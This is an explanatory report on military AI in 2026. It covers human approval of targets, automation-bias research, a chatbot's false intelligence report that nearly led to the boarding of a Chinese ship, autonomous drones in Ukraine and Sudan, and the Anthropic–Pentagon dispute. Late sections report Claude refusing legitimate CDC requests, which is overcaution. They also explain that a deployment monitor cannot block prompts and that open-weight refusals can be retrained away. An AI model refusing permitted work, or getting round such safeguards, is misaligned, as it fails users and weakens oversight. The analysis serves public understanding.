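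The memo also calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. This matters for human approval because an officer who has worked with one model for a year has probably learned where it tends to go wrong. If a different model replaces it every few months, that knowledge goes out of date, and the officer may not notice. Newer models will often make fewer mistakes, but they can also make new kinds of error.

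The memo also orders officials to measure how quickly units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects missions. It calls for benchmarks of "model objectivity", mainly meaning freedom from ideological tuning. It does not require a count of how often users accept wrong outputs. Under these measures, a unit that rejects many of the AI's suggestions could look slow to adopt it, even if the unit was right to reject them.

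Supporters of the strategy can fairly reply that delay also kills people, for instance when soldiers don't get a warning that better software would have given them, and that the memo asks only for lawful uses. The weak point in that reply is oversight. By February 2026, the Pentagon office in charge of overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

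### Doctrine, orders and bills since January

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual of procedures for choosing what to attack. It did not publish the new text, but Bloomberg obtained it. According to NDTV's version of the Bloomberg story, a new chapter on the future describes a possible move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The chapter does not authorise anyone to use such systems today. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard than approval because the attack goes ahead unless the monitoring officer intervenes.

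A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same story. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, or whether the update will cover decision support. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued that the existing definitions needed an update.

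Congress may put firmer rules into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. The Senate committee approved a set of such rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The main advantage of a statute is that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

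The House passed its own version of the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Its AI provisions include a programme for reporting and analysing AI incidents across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An incident register could eventually show how often reviewers miss errors, if staff report their own mistakes. The Senate had not begun debating its version by then because a vote to proceed had failed on 14 July. The Senate would still have to pass its version, and the two chambers would have to agree on a common text, before Kelly's provision could become law.

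### Experiments on people who check machines

An approval step protects civilians only if the person approving refuses the right cases. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people catch a machine's mistakes, at first mostly in aviation. They found two kinds of error. People follow wrong advice from a machine, and they overlook problems it fails to point out.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how often people miss events that a computer fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Students in a simulated flight task had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain events. Some had help from a very reliable but imperfect computer, and the others had no help. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with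 97% for those without it. When it made a wrong recommendation, they followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it and they knew that the gauges were always right.

Professionals can make the same mistake. A year earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. All the pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong with it.

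*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) reports an experiment much closer to targeting. Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed participants a series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking it as friend or enemy. They then showed one image again without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it was and whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and the participant could change the decision. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their choice in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% in their first decisions to about 50%, the level of chance, in their final ones.

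The task was deliberately hard. Participants had seen each image for less than a second and had only their memory to consult, so it was reasonable for them to give some weight to a second opinion. A targeting officer can, at least in principle, open another file, but one who has 20 seconds and does not open it is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a larger 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This pattern is worrying for an army that is giving chatbots to three million people, because most of them will soon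 have a little knowledge of AI.

None of these participants were targeting officers, so it would be wrong to apply the percentages to a military headquarters. Officers have training and legal duties that students lack, but they may also be exhausted or under pressure from superiors to find more targets. At least one well-documented military case fits the experiments. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

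If a system proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, then N × e × (1 − c) wrong targets get through. Israeli officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 1,000 names and catches half the mistakes would let about 50 wrong names through. A second reviewer who independently catches half of the remaining mistakes would reduce this to about 25, but one who looks at the same screen and notices the same things would leave it close to 50.

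*Automation Bias and Errors*, a 2000 paper by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice from the computer and to miss events it had not announced.

Better software makes it harder for reviewers to stay suspicious. If only 1% of proposals are wrong and an officer reviews 36 a day, the officer will see a mistake about once every three days and otherwise just confirm that the machine was right. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes a paradox: as systems become more automated, the total number of errors falls, but a larger share of them are attributable to people. The total still matters most. A system with 1% errors and a bored reviewer does less harm than one with 10% errors and an alert reviewer who catches half of them, as long as the army does not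 respond by attacking many more targets.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, CNN reported on 18 September. The report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), is based on four unnamed sources.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which summarises CNN's findings. The underlying intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot drew on open sources and secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government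 one. The published accounts also differ slightly on who combined the sources. Ynetnews writes that the system took the intercepts from government databases, whereas The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed them in.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This step probably did as much damage as the first. Officers who read such reports every day take the format as a sign that someone has weighed the sources. A chatbot's answer pasted into an email would have been recognizable, but with the usual headings and phrasing, readers had no easy way to tell that no person had worked out the conclusion.

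The report circulated across the military, and commanders planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials re-examined the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

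Defenders of human approval can claim this as a success, since people checked the machine's work and stopped the operation. But it matters a great deal why they checked. If the procedure for boarding a foreign ship requires someone to check the original intelligence before the final order, a safeguard worked, though very late. If an official merely had a doubt that morning, the United States was lucky. Keating notes that CNN's report does not explain how the error was discovered. Ynetnews writes that officials only decided to scrutinise the report shortly before the operation, which suggests that somebody chose to look and that no rule required it. This is weak evidence, since a journalist could describe a routine final check in the same words.

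Whatever prompted the last check, the earlier ones failed. The analyst did not verify the chatbot's answer, and nobody who handled the report afterwards caught the error before aircraft took off. Conditions for a late check were also unusually good, because the target was a single, slow-moving ship. Boarding it risked a clash with a nuclear power, so senior people had good reason to be nervous. A proposed strike on one building out of a thousand does not attract that kind of attention, and the school in Minab did not receive it.

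Another reason the case offers little reassurance is that it doesn't show how often people catch such errors. Outsiders heard about this one because someone caught it. An error that nobody catches may look in the files like a successful operation or an ordinary intelligence failure. One of CNN's sources said that AI hallucinations, meaning plausible but false outputs, had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

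AI seems to have made the mistake more likely, though a careless analyst could have misread the manifest without it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the sources. Another of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Without the software, an analyst would have had to write the report by hand and give reasons for the conclusion, and either step might have exposed the mistake.

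The Pentagon declined to discuss the incident, but an official told The Daily Beast that the department "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The Daily Beast's article, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, also quotes CNN reporter Zachary Cohen, who said a source had told him that in targeting there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it would not have applied to the chatbot that read the ship's manifest.

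Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for the inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and the Minab strike with unrestricted access. In their letter, quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they also criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 order on AI in national security. In October two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near-miss in a letter to President Trump that was mainly about his own use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An inspector general could find out who looked at the intelligence again and whether any rule required them to, which CNN's report leaves open.

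### How long it takes to check a thousand targets

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, so finishing in one day would require about 14 reviewers on duty at any time. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. At that pace, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours.

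| Review of 1,000 targets in a day | Working time | Reviewers at work at every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds each | 5.6 hours | One, for less than a quarter of the day |
| 20 minutes each | 333 hours | 14 |
| 20 minutes each, by two people separately | 667 hours | 28 |
| 20 minutes each, at six separate stages | 2,000 hours | 84 |

The last row roughly shows what Rosen and Anderson-Samways are asking for if "every stage" means the six groups that traditionally handle a US target, from intelligence analysts to launch crews. With 12-hour shifts, 14 posts need 28 people and 84 posts need 168.

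These are small numbers for the US armed forces, but they are large compared with the staff who were doing this kind of work. The House's defence bill would authorise $1.15 trillion for a single year. Working 12-hour shifts, the ten people once on Centcom's civilian-harm team could spend 20 minutes on each of 360 targets a day, if they did nothing else. At the same pace, the one person left after the cuts could get through 36 targets a day.

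There is no time for a 20-minute review when a rocket launcher is about to drive away. But many of the some 13,000 targets that US forces struck in the first month in Iran must have been buildings, and for fixed targets a short review is mostly a choice about staffing and tempo; the technology does not require it. Staff had prepared the first day's list beforehand, and 333 hours of review spread over four weeks is about 12 hours a day, or one person's long shift. After the opening day, US forces struck an average of a little over 400 targets a day, which six reviewers on duty at all hours could cover.

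Officers need time to check a label, but time alone is not enough, since an officer can look at a wrong label for 20 minutes without finding the error. The extra minutes give the officer a chance to open a second source, such as a recent satellite picture or the original intercept. If the rules do not require that, or the officer has no access to a second source, the longer review may be little better than the short one.

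### The case for keeping a person in charge

Scholars who defend human approval mostly accept these criticisms and conclude that armies should carry out approval properly. In the second part of their essay, Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when human engagement weakens, and that more autonomy does not have to weaken that engagement.

The remedy they propose depends on the level of autonomy. Where software only gathers data and makes recommendations, they want operators to question each output and know how the system arrived at it. Where it carries out tasks under supervision, they want a person to have to intervene or review at fixed points, because passively watching a screen is not enough. Where it selects and attacks targets within a set mission, they say human judgement has to be exercised earlier, in designing the system, limiting its use and deciding whether to authorise it.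 They combine these measures in a model called Synthesized Command and Control, which includes mandatory human checkpoints. They also want to preserve some delay, because slow procedures used to force people to pause and think, and software removes that pause unless someone deliberately restores it.

The essay reports no trials of these measures, but older experiments suggest how well they may work. In the 2000 study of crews, training that warned participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the computer had not flagged. This limit matters because Minab was an error of the second kind. Nothing on the screen showed that the building had become a school. In another study from the same year, *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew they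 would have to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. That supports the proposal to name an accountable person for each attack. It also suggests that an officer who answers mainly for speed will become faster but not more careful.

Better interfaces could help users notice errors that the screen now hides. A display could show the age of the newest image behind a label, which sources disagree, and whether a person or a program wrote the underlying report. That last detail might have stopped the Chinese ship operation days earlier. Directive 3000.09 already requires readable displays and auditable data sources for weapons, so the Pentagon would not need a new standard for targeting software. One risk is that users who see many warnings will get used to dismissing them.

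A more basic drawback of involving people earlier is that their judgements can go out of date before the attack. Early involvement can prevent whole classes of mistakes, such as allowing 20-year-old entries onto a target list, but someone or something still has to check the target shortly before the strike.

The simplest argument for approval is that a weak check is better than none. A reviewer who catches one wrong target in five saves lives, and removing that person saves no one unless the freed time goes into something better. Holbrook's experiment does not refute this, because the people in it made the original judgement and the robot second-guessed them. Evidence that approval makes everyone else careless would count against it. Analysts might send up doubtful targets because they expect a commander to catch them, while the commander assumes that the analysts have checked. The ship incident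 looks a little like this.

Armies could measure much of this cheaply. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures and record how many their screeners find. A targeting staff could do the same in exercises by slipping known errors into the queue (a school labelled as a barracks, a man with a militant's old phone number) and counting how many get through when reviewers have 20 seconds or 20 minutes, and with or without a second source. This would give a value for c, the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch, and show whether an approval rule deserves the trust officials place in it.

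## Built-in limits in autonomous drones and other weapons

Once a weapon loses contact with its operator, nobody can approve or refuse its attacks, and the only restraints are those built into it before launch. Drones over Ukraine lose contact constantly because both armies jam radio signals, and many now carry a small computer that can finish an attack without a pilot.

### The last 500 metres

Terminal guidance is software that steers a weapon over the final stretch to its target. Usually, a pilot flies the drone by its video feed, spots a lorry and marks it on the screen. The software stores how the marked area looks. In each new frame, it finds the closest match, measures how far it is from the centre of the image, and corrects the drone's course. Jammers, hills and buildings break up the pilot's video as the drone descends, but by then the drone can hit the lorry without the pilot.

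Many drones in the war steer themselves for the last 500 metres, Mother Jones reports. At 100 km/h, this takes 18 seconds, and nobody can call off the attack if the link is gone. In that time a pedestrian can walk about 25 metres and a bus at 50 km/h travels 250 metres, so a street that was empty when the pilot marked the target may have a bus in it when the drone arrives. Handing over control later shortens this period. Major Danylo Polozhukhno of a Ukrainian drone regiment says his unit's drones steer themselves over the last metres, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. At the same speed, a drone would cover 50 metres in under two seconds.

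Tracking software follows a visual pattern and does not need to identify what the pattern shows. If smoke briefly hides a lorry that the pilot has marked, the drone may lock on to a similar shape beside it. The drone is still not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot looked at that particular lorry a few seconds earlier and decided to attack it. It becomes one if a recognition program, rather than the pilot, marks the target.

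Polozhukhno said that his regiment does not use drones that select and attack targets by themselves. 24 Kanal reports that Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm the final attack, even for interceptors that hunt Russian attack drones. Yet former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine is also testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). It is unclear how those tests fit the rules.

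### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front. It hit a building next to the station and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In August the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage believe Russian operators sent the drone to the station and its software then chose what to hit there, probably a propane tank. The drone failed to get round the building on its way, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

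The drone, a cheap model called the Molniya, was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type used in the attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside the drone, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by Nvidia for robots and machine vision, which costs a few hundred dollars. Its data were unencrypted and included pictures of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

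A missing antenna alone proves little, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, because a drone without one could be flying a programmed route. The code is much better evidence, but published accounts differ on where it came from. Meduza writes that it was in the drone that struck the city, while The Insider describes Jetson modules from the wreckage of other Russian drones. The Times's reporters photographed the modules in two drones that had not exploded, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Russia has very probably tested drones in Zaporizhzhia that select their own targets. The drone that killed the three people probably selected its own target too, but on this point outsiders have to rely more on the word of Ukrainian officials. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a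 Washington research institute, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians, if the findings hold up.

The software also played a smaller part in the deaths than the phrase "killer robot" implies, because people chose the petrol station as the target. According to the local authorities, petrol stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks were among the regular targets of these tests. A human pilot with the same orders might have aimed at the same tank, but with a working link the pilot could have steered round the building or broken off the attack on seeing people beside it.

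### Claims, wreckage and documents

The Zaporizhzhia computer is unusually informative, because investigators who find a chip usually have to guess what it did. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson in a Geran-2, a long-range Russian attack drone, and that experts believe it enables target recognition and terminal guidance. The drone could therefore run such software, but the chip alone does not show that it did. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Major General Vladyslav Klochkov, who goes further and calls a newer version, the MS001, a machine that "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". He is an officer on the opposing side, and his description needs support from an examination of the software.

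A weapon's built-in limits are harder to find than its capabilities. A camera or an antenna is still recognisable after a crash, but a time limit may be one number in a file. If the Russians had encrypted the Zaporizhzhia module, investigators might never have read its list of targets. No known official document gives the boundary, timer or recognition threshold of a drone in use in Ukraine, Russia or Sudan. The public therefore knows about these limits only from a few pieces of wreckage and from people who make or sell the weapons.

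### Area, time and number of attacks

An area limit, which confines attacks to a boundary on a map, fails if it relies on satellite navigation and an enemy fakes the signal. A drone can instead work out its position by comparing what its camera sees with stored terrain pictures, like those in the Zaporizhzhia module. This method works despite radio jamming but may fail in fog or when snow covers the landmarks.

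Ukraine may have used a weapon with almost no built-in limit except the area where it operated. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the front over about ten minutes, then entered "Terminator mode", in which AI found and attacked targets. Nobody could watch the video or call the drones back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026).

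This account comes from the drones' manufacturer, who said that piloted drones later inspected the area and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. There is no public footage of the attacks, and the bodies alone do not establish which weapon killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the report as unconfirmed. If the report is true, the people who launched the drones relied on the area being free of civilians and Ukrainian soldiers. The technology site Ars Technica warned that the drones could hit either, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. The test reportedly took place during a Ukrainian counterattack, so Ukrainian soldiers could have been moving into the area after someone had set its boundaries.

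A time limit stops the search after a set period. It is easy to build, and the battery already limits flight time. A time limit also restricts how far the drone can travel, without needing navigation. Kokhanovskyy's figures imply a speed of 18 to 30 km/h, so in still air a drone that searches for ten minutes can get at most 5 kilometres from where it began. This limit would hold even if an enemy had faked the drone's position, though the drone could be anywhere in an area of almost 80 square kilometres.

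A timer that starts the search is riskier than one that ends it. Suppose a drone flies at 30 km/h for ten minutes before it begins to look for targets. It covers 5 kilometres in still air but only 2.5 against a 15 km/h headwind, so it may begin its search above the troops who launched it. In his published remarks, Kokhanovskyy does not explain whether time or position triggered Terminator mode. There is also no public evidence of a timer in any other drone in these wars, apart from the limit the battery puts on flight time.

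A cap on the number of attacks matters for drones that drop several bombs and, above all, for groups of drones. A drone that blows itself up can attack only once, but ten of them can make ten attacks, so a limit of one attack per drone restrains very little if the army can launch as many as it likes. The Zaporizhzhia drones were not transmitting, so they could not warn each other by radio of a mistake or tell each other that a target was already destroyed. They probably also ran the same recognition software. If it mistakes a school bus for a military lorry, all six drones may make that mistake about the same bus. A useful cap would apply to the whole launch and would have to be set beforehand, but no army in these wars has published one.

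### Target class and confidence

A target-class limit permits attacks only on certain kinds of object, such as tanks or radars. Engineers train a model on labelled pictures of these objects, and the weapon ignores anything else the model detects. The Zaporizhzhia code is the best public evidence of any built-in limit in the three wars, because investigators say they read the target categories in the software. However, those categories included propane tanks, and a target-class limit protects civilians only if its list of permitted targets leaves out civilian objects.

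Even a weapon limited to a list of purely military objects can still attack the wrong target. An image model may correctly identify a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender, but if it was trained only to recognise tanks, it has probably not learned to check for surrender. Models also do badly in places unlike those they were trained on. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned its targets in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. The paper adds that engineers who keep adjusting a weapon until it passes tests in one region can make it worse in others, including some that its training data covered.

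In 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery killed two British airmen because its target class for anti-radar missiles was too wide. The system classified their Tornado as one of these missiles because its flight fitted the criteria. The British defence ministry's inquiry, published in 2004, found the criteria too broad because they were based on the many anti-radar missiles in the world, when they should have matched the much smaller threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, also did not respond, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

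The Tornado accident shows that the choice of criteria can matter more than the quality of the sensor. The radar accurately tracked a real object, and the computer correctly applied a rule that should not have covered that aircraft. Because people fired at the Tornado, the accident does not show what a fully autonomous battery would have done.

A confidence threshold is the minimum score the model must give an object before the weapon may attack it. The score is attached to a label, such as 0.85 for "military lorry". In unfamiliar conditions, a score of 0.85 may not mean that the label has an 85% chance of being right, because a model can give a high score to an object unlike anything in its training data. Commanders may easily mistake the score for that probability.

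The risk to civilians at a given threshold also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In a district with 100 lorries, of which 5 are military, a model might score 90% of the military lorries and 5% of the civilian ones above the threshold. The drone may then attack 4.5 military lorries and 4.75 civilian ones on average, so more than half of the lorries it may attack are civilian. Raising the threshold might lower the rates to 60% and 1%. The drone may then attack an average of 3 military lorries and about 1 civilian one, but it misses 2 of the 5 military lorries. On a stretch of front with no civilian lorries, the original threshold would put none at risk.

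A commander whose drones are coming back without finding anything, or crashing unused, will want a lower threshold. In many designs, this would mean changing one number, and nobody outside the unit would notice. No military or manufacturer has published the threshold of a weapon in use in these wars.

### Calling off an attack

An abort link is a radio, satellite or cable connection through which an operator can cancel an attack. Some manufacturers advertise one. The American company AeroVironment says operators can "wave off" its small Switchblade attack drone even late in its approach. Ukraine has used the Switchblade since 2022. Both Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps them connected under jamming until the cable snaps.

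An important design choice for a weapon with a radio link is what it does when the signal disappears. If it breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the operator can no longer abort it. Drones with terminal guidance carry on, so an army can truthfully say that its drones have an abort function even if it can't use that function in the last 18 seconds. The drones from Zaporizhzhia and Chasiv Yar, as described, had no link from the start, so they could not be aborted at all.

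A short loss of control can be enough to cause an accident. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion article by a campaigner for binding rules, mentions a US Navy test in which a drone boat escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tug to capsize, and the Coast Guard had to rescue the tug's captain. She gives no cause, so it is hard to say which safeguard failed. This happened even though people at the test wanted the boat to stop. Three minutes is ten times as long as the final approach of a drone with terminal guidance, and long enough for a drone flying at 100 km/h to travel 5 kilometres.

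A self-destruct mechanism is meant for a weapon that finds no target or loses its way. When a timer runs out, the battery runs low or the search fails, the mechanism detonates the charge or, more safely, permanently disables the fuze. This prevents civilians from later finding a live warhead on the ground. The explosion can also hurt people, particularly over a town, so the weapon may need to reach a safe place first. The mechanism itself can fail, for instance if a crash cuts the power.

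Several of the Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia did not explode and stayed largely intact. Either they had no self-destruct mechanism or it did not work. In Sudan, soldiers recovered an unexploded one-way attack drone after an attack on a government building in July 2024, and Human Rights Watch (2024) published a photograph of it. Investigators have learned far more from intact drones than they would have from fragments, and an army might want its drones to self-destruct for that reason alone.

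### Drones in Sudan

Drones in Sudan's civil war have killed far more civilians than the autonomous drones reported in Ukraine. *Drones account for nearly three-quarters of Sudan war deaths this year* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office confirmed 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drone strikes. The true toll is probably higher. Both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), use drones.

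There is little sign that these drones choose their own targets. Mother Jones writes that the UN's figures include strikes by "semi-autonomous drones", but it does not explain what the drones did by themselves, and the term could mean just an autopilot. UN investigators have verified the use of Turkish-made Akinci drones and Yiha III loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they strike, in attacks they attribute to the army, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. The Straits Times' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* reports that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped to operate and maintain the opposing RSF's drones and other advanced weapons, which suggests that these weapons need human crews.

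Human Rights Watch also found that people controlled the drones in earlier attacks. It verified two videos from drones that fighters on the army's side apparently flew over Khartoum North in early 2024. One shows a drone dropping a munition on people loading sacks at a flour mill, with no weapons in view. The researchers worked from pictures on social media, so they could identify many of the drones but could not inspect their software. No public source describes an area limit, a threshold or any other built-in restriction on a drone in this war.

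Built-in limits could in principle have prevented some of the worst attacks. In Kalogi, in South Kordofan, successive strikes hit a kindergarten, then the people who came to help, then a vehicle taking the wounded to hospital. The strikes killed 114 people, around 60 of them children. A drone programmed not to release weapons over schools and hospitals marked on its map might have stopped the first strike, even if the operator wanted to carry it out. But forces that choose such targets would have a strong reason to delete the map. The foreign manufacturer would therefore have to lock the limit so that the buyer could not remove it, and keep the map up to date during the war.

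## Restrictions set by AI companies and trained into models

A weapon's maker can build in a timer or a boundary because it knows roughly how the buyer will use the weapon. The uses of a general-purpose language model such as Claude or ChatGPT are harder to predict, because the same model can summarise a supply report and rank bombing targets. The company that sells the model to an armed force can write limits into the contract or train the model to refuse certain tasks. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, went to court over both methods. Much of what outsiders know about how such restrictions work on classified networks comes from that case.

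### Contract terms and trained refusals

Contractual restrictions rely on the customer to comply. The Pentagon used Claude under a policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. If an officer had let Claude pick targets for a group of drones, Anthropic would not have known unless someone told the company.

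Restrictions trained into a model work without anyone monitoring its use. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of written principles, which it calls a constitution, and has disabled some tasks, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons. Judge Gregory Katsas describes this training in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A model trained this way can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts, probably because a question about a dangerous pathogen looks much the same whoever asks it. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

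The commercial version of Claude has a third layer, software that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a weak form of this layer. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. The records stay with the customer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude Gov once it runs on a classified network. To change its behaviour, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before they let anyone use it. The Pentagon can reject the new model, but it would normally need the developer's help to remove a refusal from the old one. Developers of open-weight models, however, publish the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, so a buyer with enough skill can retrain such a model and remove its refusals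 without asking the developer.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon did not object to Anthropic's restrictions at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

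Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. Tests could confirm or refute his claim about reliability, but better software would not resolve his objection to surveillance, which concerns a gap in the law.

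Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, his objection to this arrangement is a good one, because an officer with a minute to stop an incoming missile has no time to call a supplier. The two sides could have solved the problem by writing an exception for missile defence into the contract. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies.

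On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

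### The supply chain designation

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal authority for this ban.

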